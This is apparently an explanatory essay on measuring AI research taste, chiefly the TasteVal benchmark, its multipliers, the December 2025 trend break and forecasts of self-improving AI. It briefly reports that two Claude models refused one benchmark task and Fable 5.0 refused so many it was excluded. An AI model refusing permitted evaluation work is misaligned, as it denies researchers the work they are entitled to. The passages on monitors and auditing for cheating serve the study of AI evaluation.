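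Simulated worlds may also reward puzzle solving more than research judgment. Changing the laws of physics stops a model from reciting them, but it makes some correct background knowledge misleading. Experienced researchers rely on knowing which approaches usually work, and a test that removes this advantage mostly measures reasoning from data. Jansen and colleagues kept their world realistic for this reason.

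Environments built from papers let an agent use its background knowledge, but the agent may remember the paper itself. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose five papers that probably appeared after the models' training data ended, limited web searches to material from before October 2024, and blocked 160 related web addresses. Newer models may have trained on all five papers. *PhysGym* varies how much background information an agent receives, which can help detect recall. If an agent's score drops sharply when familiar names are removed, the agent may have been remembering the answer, but it may also have lost information that any researcher would use.

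The human solution is also only one good answer. The successful ResearchGym run used a different method from the withheld one, so it would have been a mistake to mark the agent down for departing from the paper's direction. A paper shows that one direction works but rarely that the others fail, and a designer needs to know both to measure excess persistence. To test whether a direction fails, the designer could choose an approach that agents keep taking, such as the one in those 20 runs, and give a competent programmer a full budget to pursue it. If it never beat the existing method, that would be good evidence of a natural dead end, with nothing planted for an agent to notice.

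## Separating experiment choice from coding skill

Agents in ResearchGym often failed even after the researchers described the missing method to them, because they couldn't get it to work. A low score there may reflect weak code rather than weak ideas. One solution is to have the same programmer implement every agent's ideas, so that a bug like the one in the arithmetic project can't make a better idea look worse.

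TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) applies this idea to whole projects. The model under test chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. rTaste also used common executors to write the code, but its agents committed to five experiments before any experiment ran. In TasteVal, the model learns from each result before it chooses the next experiment.

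### The Researcher and the Coder

Jaffe and Sherburn call the model under test the Researcher. It can read the task and its data, search the web, keep notes and describe experiments in words, but it can't run experiments itself. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8 working in Claude Code, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code. Human experts direct the same Coder, and nobody tells the Coder whether it is working for a person or a model.

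The paper gives an example from a task that is not in the benchmark. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, from web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text in each language. Every language counts equally, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher therefore has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, which pages to throw out and how to order the rest.

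In the example, the Researcher's first experiment gives each language an equal share and filters nothing, which requires repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. The result is a baseline for judging later selections. The experiment's description specifies how to shuffle the documents, which training settings to use and which figures to report, so the Coder has little left to decide. The Researcher can watch the training curves during the run and cancel it.

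Two monitors, both also Opus 4.8, enforce the division of labor. One reads each description before the Coder gets it and rejects any that contain code or low-level instructions, or that are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other reads each report and sends it back if the Coder has interpreted the results, suggested a next step or revealed a score on the hidden test data. The only scores the Researcher sees are from a separate validation set.

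Another copy of Opus 4.8, the Liaison, answers questions about the Coder's progress, so a Researcher can find out whether a long step is slow or stuck. All the experts used it, asking a median of 28 questions per run. The models asked at least one question in 69% of their runs, with a median of four in those runs.

### Eight tasks and 24 experts

The eight tasks include selecting training data, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Some tasks use text and others use images. Each model makes six runs per task, and each run has 40 hours of H100 time and 120 hours of wall-clock time. GPU time counts only while the GPU is busy, so the time a Researcher spends thinking between experiments counts only against the 120 hours.

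Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and keep them secret so that later models can't learn the solutions in training. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the tasks are fair or resemble research at a leading laboratory. The rules require each Researcher to use its whole GPU budget. It can abandon an approach but not the whole project, so TasteVal doesn't test decisions about whether a project is worth finishing.

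Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts with recent experience at leading companies and research institutions, including OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the relevant literature before starting. They then worked with the same budgets as the models and without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

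The average of a model's six runs has to match the best expert on each task, which is harder than matching a typical expert. But the experts had to learn how to direct the Coder. In the experts' best runs, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the experts' rejected proposals were turned down for missing details, and across all the experts, rejections became much rarer as the runs went on. A rejected proposal used no GPU time, so the rejections probably did the experts little harm. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) adds that the experts may not represent the most experienced researchers.

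### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

TasteVal's main measure compares how much GPU time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

Compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours ÷ model's GPU hours

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a given score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2x, which Jaffe and Sherburn treat as twice the experimental taste. The experiments run one after another, so 2x means the model takes half the time on the same GPU. It does not mean the model could finish in the same time with half as many GPUs.

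Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. The run that ended lower counts as having used all 40 hours, and the other as having used only the hours it took to first reach that score.

The performance multiplier ignores time and compares how far each run improved on a naive baseline, a deliberately weak submission:

Performance multiplier = (model's final score − naive score) ÷ (expert's final score − naive score)

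Suppose that the naive score in the arithmetic project is 40% and the expert reaches 50% at the end of 40 hours. Three models might compare with the expert as follows:

| | Comparison score | Time to reach it | Model's final score | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Expert 40 hours, model 20 | 55% | 2x | 1.5x |
| Model B | 50% | Expert 40 hours, model 20 | 70% | 2x | 3x |
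| Model C | 45% | Expert 8 hours, model 40 | 45% | 0.2x | 0.5x |

Model B improves twice as much as Model A but gets the same compute multiplier. Once a model passes the expert's final score of 50%, nothing it does afterwards can change the comparison, even if it finds a far better method in its last ten hours.

To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with the best runs of Claude Opus 5 and then convert the result into expert units. If a new model is 0.8 times as efficient as the best Opus 5 runs, and those runs are three times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4x. The researchers estimate the conversion factor from models they can compare with both Opus 5 and the experts. They assume the factor is the same at every score level, although it varies up to ninefold between tasks. The multipliers for the newest models are therefore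 partly inferred, not measured directly against a person.

A tiny difference in score can also change the compute multiplier fourfold when both runs stop improving early. Suppose the model and the expert both make their last improvement at hour 20. If the model ends slightly ahead, the expert counts as having used 40 hours and the model gets 2x, but if the model ends slightly behind, it counts as having used 40 hours and gets 0.5x.

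Many runs level off. Only 43% of the runs by Claude Fable 5.1 improved after hour 30, and only 21% of those by GPT-5. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers with a geometric mean, in which 2x and 0.5x average to 1x. Averaging over many runs and tasks therefore smooths out these jumps, but the multiplier from a single run means little.

### Results against the experts

The table gives results for ten of the models' standard configurations and the expert baseline, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

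| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
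| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 (0.24–0.85) | 0.78 (0.49–1.14) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model whose entire interval for the compute multiplier is above 1. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 may also be more efficient than the experts, but the data are not enough to establish it. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so their results cover seven. When everyone is scored on the same seven tasks, their multipliers hardly change, at 2.25x for Opus 5.5 and 1.68x for Fable 5.1.

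Opus 5.5 has a compute multiplier of 2.30x, but it improved on the naive baseline by only about 14% more than the experts did. Later improvements usually take longer to find, so a small lead in the final score can correspond to many hours of GPU time. The same effect appears below the expert level. GPT-5 achieved about half of the experts' improvement, but its compute multiplier implies that the experts needed only about five of the 40 hours to get that far.

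Exame points out that the figure of 2.3 describes efficiency on these tasks and does not mean the model is 2.3 times better than a researcher at research in general. The figure also does not seem to come from cheating. An auditing agent checked every submission for violations such as training on the validation set, and the researchers confirmed its findings by hand. They found no violations in the final submissions of the top four models.

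### How people and models worked

In their first experiment, the strongest experts repeated the same training run to measure how much the score varied. If a later change raised the score by less than that, they disregarded the gain unless they had more evidence. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less basis for deciding whether a small gain was real.

The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 often combined several training runs in one experiment. The best expert runs averaged 49 proposed experiments, about twice as many as the top models' runs. Because one of Fable's experiments could contain several ideas, the higher count does not show that the experts tried more of them.

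Combining runs makes it harder to drop an idea halfway. The experts cancelled an average of 5.4 experiments in their best runs, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5, 0.6 for Fable 5.1 and 0.1 for GPT-6 Astra. When Fable did cancel an experiment, it was usually because of a bug. The agents in the shadow evaluations seemed to have the opposite fault, because they abandoned whole hypotheses after small tests. But cancelling an experiment is a smaller decision than abandoning a direction, and the same model could be too slow to cancel experiments and too quick to abandon directions.

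The top models matched or beat experts who had better experimental habits. One possible explanation is that Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have low noise, which makes repeated runs less useful. Another is that the score depends on the submission, not on what the Researcher believes about it. If a model adds five changes to its training recipe, and two help while the other three are harmless, it gets the same score as an expert who knows which two mattered. The expert has learned more that would be useful in the next project, but TasteVal ends before the expert can use it.

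Older models tried a narrower range of approaches. Models such as o1 often found one solution that worked and used the rest of the budget to adjust its settings.

Opus 5's compute multiplier rose when the model thought for longer, from 0.58x at low reasoning effort to 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at the maximum. The researchers then built a scaffold that didn't let the model sit idle while an experiment ran until it had written 200,000 tokens. With this scaffold, Opus 5 commonly predicted results in numbers before seeing them, listed conditions for cancelling an experiment and searched the literature more widely, all habits that a supervisor might teach a student. On six of the tasks, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5 at maximum effort, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement may be due to chance.

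### What the Coder contributes

A Coder with good judgment could make up for a poor Researcher by quietly improving its experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn try to prevent this by forbidding the Coder to change what the Researcher specified, run experiments of its own or explain the results. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder must mark the experiment as failed and say what was missing.

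The monitor that checks descriptions agreed with the researchers' labels in all 30 test cases. This is encouraging, but a monitor that was wrong 5% of the time would still have a 21% chance of matching all 30. The monitor for reports reads only the main text, so it would miss a suggestion in an attached file.

Some of the Coder's judgment will still affect the experiment despite these checks, because no description covers everything. The rules tell the Coder not to fill in significant gaps, but it can fill in minor ones and has to decide which those are. In the arithmetic project, the Researcher might ask for training on worked solutions without giving a maximum length for each example. If the Coder chose a limit that cut off the working, it would recreate the original bug through what looked like a routine choice.

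The Coder also does much of the checking. It can find and fix a bug before reporting to the Researcher, so TasteVal mostly does not test whether a model would find mistakes in its own code. A Researcher that got 41% when it expected 55% could still request an inspection of the training examples. That would show good judgment, but a careful Coder would often make it unnecessary.

These contributions could affect the ranking of models if they help some Researchers more than others. Opus 4.8 might follow descriptions from other Claude models more easily, which could favor the Claude models over GPT models and people. A model might also propose an ambitious experiment that Opus 4.8 can't implement, and score lower than a model that proposes something simple. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that a different Coder could change both the multipliers and their trend.

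As a test of whether working through a Coder held the model back, Opus 4.8 repeated all eight tasks alone, choosing and coding its own experiments. It scored 0.80x, compared with 0.84x when it directed the Coder. The ratio of the Coder result to the solo result is 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so a fairly large difference in either direction is possible. When it worked alone, the model did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase random changes in the validation score.

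This is reasonable evidence that describing experiments in words did not badly handicap Opus 4.8. But the same model wrote the code in both arrangements, although at different levels of reasoning effort, so the comparison can't show how much of the score comes from the Coder. Working through Opus 4.8 must make a much bigger difference for a weak programmer such as GPT-4. The split is meant to have this effect, but it also means GPT-4's multiplier doesn't measure what GPT-4 could have achieved alone.

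Every TasteVal result depends on a single Coder. In rTaste, one of the two common executors produced far more unsound experiments than the other. Using another company's model as the Coder in TasteVal would be a better test. If the ranking of Researchers stayed the same, the Coder's own judgment would be less of a concern.

### Taste or metric optimization

Someone could object that TasteVal measures metric optimization, the skill of raising a given number efficiently, rather than what researchers mean by taste. On this view, taste matters most before there is a number to raise. A researcher with good taste notices that a question is worth asking, finds a way to measure progress on it, and recognizes when the measure has become misleading. TasteVal's designers have done all of this before the Researcher starts.

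The objection is partly about definitions. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which it compares to picking a mountain, from tactical taste, which it compares to choosing how to climb it. TasteVal tests only tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste more broadly, but they say TasteVal measures only the experimental part. They also warn that forecasts based on TasteVal will be too high if the other parts improve more slowly.

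The distinction affects how people use the results. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited TasteVal as one reason he thinks fully self-improving AI is now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. Exame replies that the models in the test did not have to choose a scientific problem, train a new AI system or decide how to change themselves. A system that improved itself without human help would have to do all three.

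The tasks are also easier to measure than much of frontier research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the validation data closely resemble the test data. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks at 7.5 on METR's 16-factor "messiness" scale, compared with about 3.7 for METR's earlier tasks. But this is their own rating, and they concede that the factors missing from TasteVal are among the most important in frontier research.

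To find out how much the models relied on a clear target, the researchers made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring function and the validation data. The instructions said that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, so the Researcher had to devise its own measure of progress:

| | Normal version | Scoring hidden | Share of normal multiplier kept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12x | 0.54x | 49% (19–104%) |
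| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14x | 0.057x | 40% (13–110%) |

Both multipliers fell by roughly half, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also favors the experts, who had worked with the scoring function. Their performance might have fallen as much without it, so the results do not show that people are better than models at working without one.

Both models nearly always responded by building their own evaluation data. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for an unknown measure is close to what the objection means by taste, and Opus 5 seems to have done it better. However, Opus 5 lost about as large a share of its multiplier as Opus 4.5 did, so its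 better choice of data brought no clear advantage.

The novelty of the solutions bears on the objection too. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes:

- Tuned submissions followed an existing recipe and mostly adjusted its settings.
- Composed submissions combined published components in a way that had not appeared before.
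- Modified submissions changed the structure of at least one published component.
- Invented submissions had at least one structural component that did not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, which included ideas that failed. For each model before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one of the 30 submissions that Fable labeled counted as modified. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress on TasteVal has come mainly from shallow and moderate optimization, and say that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

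The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty GPU hours on a fixed problem may be too little time for invention, or the problems may not need it. The absence of invented submissions therefore doesn't show that the models had worse taste than the experts, but it does mean that TasteVal has yet to reward the kind of originality researchers admire in each other.

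The labels also suggest that success took more than adjusting settings. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5x were labeled tuned, while most from runs above that level were labeled composed. Combining methods may work better, or stronger models may both combine methods more often and do everything else better. Either way, the successful runs usually involved choosing which published ideas would work together, which is part of a researcher's judgment even when someone else sets the goal.

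The objection is therefore right about how much of research TasteVal covers, but it goes too far if it assumes that optimizing a metric needs no judgment. Running an ordinary optimization program on the tasks could help show how much judgment they require. The program would start from a standard recipe and try different settings automatically within the same 40 GPU hours. If it came close to the experts, much of the multiplier would reflect efficient search. If it stayed near the naive baseline, the choice of what to try would matter more. The published results compare models only with one another and with people, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. Having experts attempt the versions with hidden scoring would also show whether having to decide what counts as progress hurts models more than people.

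## Comparing one model generation with the next

Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.30x describes one model in the autumn of 2026. To measure how fast research judgment is improving, an evaluator has to test models from different years and keep everything else the same. That is difficult over three years because the tools, the prompts and the judge models improve too.

### What has to stay the same

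When evaluators give a new model new tasks, a better grade could mean a better agent or just easier tasks. Kirgis and colleagues will face this problem in their next shadow evaluations, which will need new questions. If evaluators reuse the old tasks, newer models may have seen the solutions in training. Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's eight tasks secret for this reason, but they still couldn't give every model the same set. The two newest Claude models refused one task, and an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.0, refused so many that Jaffe and Sherburn left it out of the series.

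Every model in TasteVal had 40 GPU hours, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not limit how much text it could write while planning. They ran almost every reasoning model at its highest reasoning setting, which was "high" for o1 and GPT-5 but "max" for most of the 2026 models. Opus 5's multiplier more than doubled between its lowest and highest settings, so some of the progress between generations may come from longer thinking before each experiment. This would not matter to a laboratory that is short of GPUs, but testing whether newer models understand research better would require holding the amount of thinking constant as well as the GPU hours.

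A change of scaffold or prompt wording can also look like progress. The scaffold that made Opus 5 think more between experiments improved its efficiency by as much as 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate, if the estimate is right. On TASTE, a reworded prompt raised Opus 5's score by 11 points, more than the gap between Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8.

Using the same scaffold for every model is not always fair, though. GPT-4 and GPT-4o can't use tools reliably over a long run, so Jaffe and Sherburn gave them a simpler scaffold in which they only have to propose the next experiment. In preliminary tests, o1 and o3 did equally well in both scaffolds, which suggests that the switch did not distort the comparison much.

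The coding agent has to stay the same across generations because a better one would write fewer bugs, raising a model's score even if the model chose no better experiments. If Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Opus 4.8 as the Coder, they would also have to rerun the older models and the human experts. In tests that use a judge, changing the judge would also distort the comparison. An evaluator who switched from the stricter of rTaste's two novelty judges to the more lenient one between generations would record a 30% rise in novelty even if novelty had not changed.

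Human baselines can change too. An expert who attempts a task in 2027 can read papers published in 2026, and the best of five experts will usually beat the best of two. TasteVal compares all its models with the same human runs, so a multiplier of 1x always refers to experts working in 2026, even for a model released in 2023.

### A chain of three references

A fixed human baseline can't separate models that are far below it. Suppose the expert in the arithmetic project submits a first model at hour 2, and it scores 44%. One AI model ends at 43% and another at 41%. Neither matches the expert's first submission, so both get a compute multiplier of 2 ÷ 40, or 0.05x, although one did better. The baseline also can't separate models that beat the expert's final score, because gains beyond that score don't count.

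Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5 at maximum effort as references. Each reference combines several runs by taking the least GPU time that any of them needed to reach each score. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, assigning the experts the release date of Opus 4.8.

To put all the results in expert units, Jaffe and Sherburn estimate how efficient the references are relative to each other. They do this separately for each task, using only models whose multipliers against two neighboring references are both between 0.05x and 3.0x. Suppose one such model has a multiplier of 3.0x against GPT-4 and 0.06x against the experts. The experts are then 3.0 ÷ 0.06, or 50, times as efficient as GPT-4. If a second model gives a ratio of 40, the geometric mean of the two ratios is about 45. A weak model that is 1.5 times as efficient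 as GPT-4 would then get 1.5 ÷ 45, or about 0.03x, in expert units.

New references can extend the scale without changing old scores. But an error in one ratio shifts the scores of every model beyond it in the chain, so an error in the ratio between the experts and Opus 5 could make recent progress look too fast. Jaffe and Sherburn checked for this by comparing every model directly with the experts, by using every model as a link in the chain, and by changing the limits of 0.05x and 3.0x. In each case the median estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months, so the trend does not seem to come from the chaining.

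### The break in December 2025

The series has 20 models, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the trend to the 17 that were at the frontier when released, leaving out GLM 5.3 and two Kimi models.

If the multiplier doubled at a constant rate, its logarithm would follow a straight line over time. One line fits these models poorly. The early and late models lie above it and those in the middle lie below, as they would if growth had been slow and then sped up. A Chow test measures how much better two separate lines fit, one before a chosen date and one after:

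F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − 4)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of models. Jaffe and Sherburn tried every release date that left at least three models on each side. F was highest, at 26.5, for December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

Searching many dates for the highest F will often turn up a fairly high one by luck. The researchers therefore ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series with no break, and fewer than one in a thousand gave an F this high. They ran the search on the performance multiplier too, which depends only on final scores:

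| | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, before the break | 14.0 months | 6.6–54 months |
| Compute multiplier, since the break | 3.0 months | 1.7–5.0 months |
| Performance multiplier, whole period | 14.6 months | 8.4–29.8 months |

The recent speed-up in the compute multiplier does not depend on one or two models. Without the two newest models, the doubling time is still about 3.0 months, and 82% of resampled datasets still show a break. The date of the break is less certain, since it falls at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the resampled datasets and at GPT-5.4, a later model, in 20%. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the doubling time accounts for this uncertainty.

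The early trend is much less certain, because only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2. The test also shows only that a single straight line doesn't fit. Gradually accelerating growth would produce the same result, so the test doesn't show that something changed suddenly in December 2025. GPT-5.2 was also the only reasoning model that did not run at its highest setting. If that lowered its score, the line after the break starts too low and rises too steeply, though one model out of eleven can't account for much of the slope.

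### Why final scores show a slower trend

The compute multiplier and the performance multiplier come from the same runs, but the last few points of a score usually take the longest to gain. Suppose a naive submission in the arithmetic project scores 40%, and the expert reaches 44% after 5 hours, 46% after 10, 48% after 20 and 50% after 40. Four generations of models each finish two points higher than the one before:

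| Generation | Final score | Expert's time to reach it | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | 5 hours | 0.125x | 0.4x |
| Second | 46% | 10 hours | 0.25x | 0.6x |
| Third | 48% | 20 hours | 0.5x | 0.8x |
| Fourth | 50% | 40 hours | 1x | 1x |

The compute multiplier doubles with each generation, while the performance multiplier rises by 50%, then 33%, then 25%.

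In this example the compute multiplier grows quickly but does not accelerate. It would accelerate if the expert's progress slowed more sharply. If the expert reached 48% at hour 10 and needed the other 30 hours for the last two points, the step from the third generation to the fourth would quadruple the compute multiplier, even though the models had improved by the same two points as before. Some of the acceleration in TasteVal could arise this way, as models reach scores where experts progress slowly.

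The published results are consistent with this explanation. The performance multiplier rose about 2.4-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but only 1.6-fold between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, while the compute multiplier rose fourfold and then eightfold. Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated the results as if the runs had ended earlier, when scores were still rising quickly. This brought the two trends closer together. The compute multiplier's recent doubling time got longer, while the performance multiplier's fell from 14.6 months with a 40-hour budget to 10.5 months with a 5-hour budget.

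Final scores may also have accelerated a little. The F statistic for the performance multiplier also peaked at GPT-5.2, but a peak that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time. With only 17 models, the test could easily miss a modest acceleration.

The compute multiplier is more useful to a laboratory that wants to reach a known level of performance with fewer GPU hours, while the performance multiplier is more useful to one that wants to know how much better its results will be after a fixed 40 hours. The performance multiplier does not support the idea that the quality of models' results doubles every three months. Exame points out that the three-month figure also does not mean that models' general intelligence doubles each quarter.

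### From the trend to forecasts

The AI Futures Model uses the faster trend because it treats taste as a multiplier on scarce computing power. Its input is how much taste improves with each gain in general capability, which Jaffe and Sherburn measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, had chosen settings that imply a doubling about every 8 points.

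When Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations with their own figure, the model's probability of a taste-only singularity rose to 88% and its median date for superintelligence moved to 2028.9. Its probability of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

They describe these results as "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", because the calculation assumes that the recent rate will continue and will also apply to research on large clusters and to skills TasteVal doesn't test. Even if these assumptions hold, the 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original 8. TasteVal is therefore some evidence for a faster rate than he assumed, but it doesn't rule out his rate.

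A second calculation uses Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could sustain progress in algorithms on its own. This requires each ECI point to raise research effort by more than 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17%. They estimated the actual effect at about 0.09, without counting research taste. Better taste would make experiments more productive, adding up to ln 2 ÷ 4.6, or 0.15, per ECI point. With that addition, progress in the model sustains itself over most of the range they consider plausible for another input, the return to better researchers.

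That result requires AI to direct every experiment, with no research money going to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The amount of work laboratories hand over to AI therefore matters as much here as the quality of the models' taste.

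Jack Clark of Anthropic drew a bolder conclusion. In May, he put the chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). In October, he moved his expected date to 2027 in his newsletter, Import AI, based partly on TasteVal's three-month doubling time and partly on recent mathematical results that seemed creative, according to NDTV. The mathematical results are separate evidence and bear on originality, which no model has yet shown on TasteVal. TasteVal alone is a weak reason to move the date by a year, since the final scores from the same runs show no clear acceleration.

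### OpenAI's success rates on its own research

In its November report, OpenAI estimated that agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled between March and October, to 46%. The figures come from internal measurements of work that researchers chose to delegate. No benchmark can fully reproduce such real work, but the generations of agents were not all given the same test. Both the success rate and the task lengths are estimates.

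The models changed between March and October, but OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks may have changed too. Researchers also had seven more months to learn how to instruct agents. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the November report used an updated method, so its figures may not be comparable with those OpenAI published in September.

A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate, because success varies so much with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth of them to three-fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. A comparison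 could also understate improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

The success rate also mixes judgment with execution. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out whether worked solutions improve a small model's arithmetic. She has chosen the question, but the agent has to design a fair comparison, write the code, run it and interpret the result, and it can fail at any of these steps. It can also fail because the request was ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upward to allow for such cases, and still concludes that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes.

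Success rates for separate kinds of work are only weak evidence about research judgment. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. The gap could mean that coding holds agents back more than interpretation does, or the analysis tasks may just have been easier. The article also lists research judgment and experiment planning among the agents' remaining weaknesses, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

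OpenAI could make the series more informative by saving a sample of the March tasks, with the files as they were then, and giving them to each new generation of agents. If the October agents also completed about 46% of the March tasks, a change in what researchers delegate could not explain the rise. Rerunning the tasks with a fixed coding agent would then show how much of the improvement came from better decisions.

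## Run-to-run variation, sample size and cost

If OpenAI gave its March tasks to a new generation of agents, the success rate would probably change a little even if the agents were no better, because an agent rarely does the same thing twice. An evaluator has to know how much a score can vary by chance before she interprets a change. That depends on how many runs, tasks and raters her budget allows.

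### Where the variation comes from

If the same agent attempts the arithmetic project six times, its final scores will differ because the agent's model chooses its words partly at random and because training a small model twice gives slightly different results. Accidents also contribute, though they were rare in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn report that errors at model providers delayed the Researcher or the Coder by more than 100 minutes in only 0.8% of runs.

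Scores also vary between tasks. An agent that is good at selecting training data may be poor at making a model resist adversarial prompts, so its average score depends on which tasks the evaluator wrote. In TasteVal, multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

Human and model raters both add variation to grades. Kirgis and colleagues cite an estimate from the NeurIPS experiments that half of the variation in review scores was subjective. If that half is independent across reviewers, averaging three reviewers' scores would cut the subjective share to a quarter. Each paper in the shadow evaluations has only one published expert review, so nobody can tell how much of the grade came from the reviewer.

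The agent that writes the code may implement the same description slightly differently each time, which adds to the variation between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn mention this noise but did not measure it separately. A different coding agent might also shift every score, as the gap between rTaste's two executors suggests. TasteVal has only one Coder, so extra runs would not show how far its results depend on that choice, and a confidence interval computed from them would not include that uncertainty.

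### More tasks or more runs

Statisticians measure variation by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If an agent attempts T tasks n times each, its average score has this variance:

Variance of the average = task variance ÷ T + run variance ÷ (T × n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical gap between this average and the one the evaluator would get from unlimited tasks and runs. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.0 between tasks and 0.5 between runs of the same task. With eight tasks and six runs each, the variance is 1.0² ÷ 8 + 0.5² ÷ 48, or about 0.130, and the standard error is 0.36. Other designs compare as follows:

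| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 6 | 48 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 12 | 96 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 6 | 96 | 0.26 |
| 48 | 1 | 48 | 0.16 |

Doubling the runs per task leaves the standard error at 0.36, while doubling the tasks lowers it to 0.26. Spreading the original 48 runs across 48 different tasks would lower it to 0.16.

A study with one run per task is therefore more reliable than it sounds. rTaste ran each task once, but Kanke calculated its confidence intervals from the differences between seven papers, which already include the noise between runs.

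Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. An agent that always scores 50% has the same average as one that alternates between 30% and 70%. A laboratory that can make several attempts and recognize the best one would prefer the erratic agent, but one with time for only a single attempt might not.

### TasteVal's two-level bootstrap

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate their uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by resampling its own data. For a model that attempted all eight tasks, a program randomly draws eight tasks from those eight, allowing repeats. For each task drawn, it draws six of the model's runs on that task, again allowing repeats. It then recalculates the multiplier from the whole sample. The program does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

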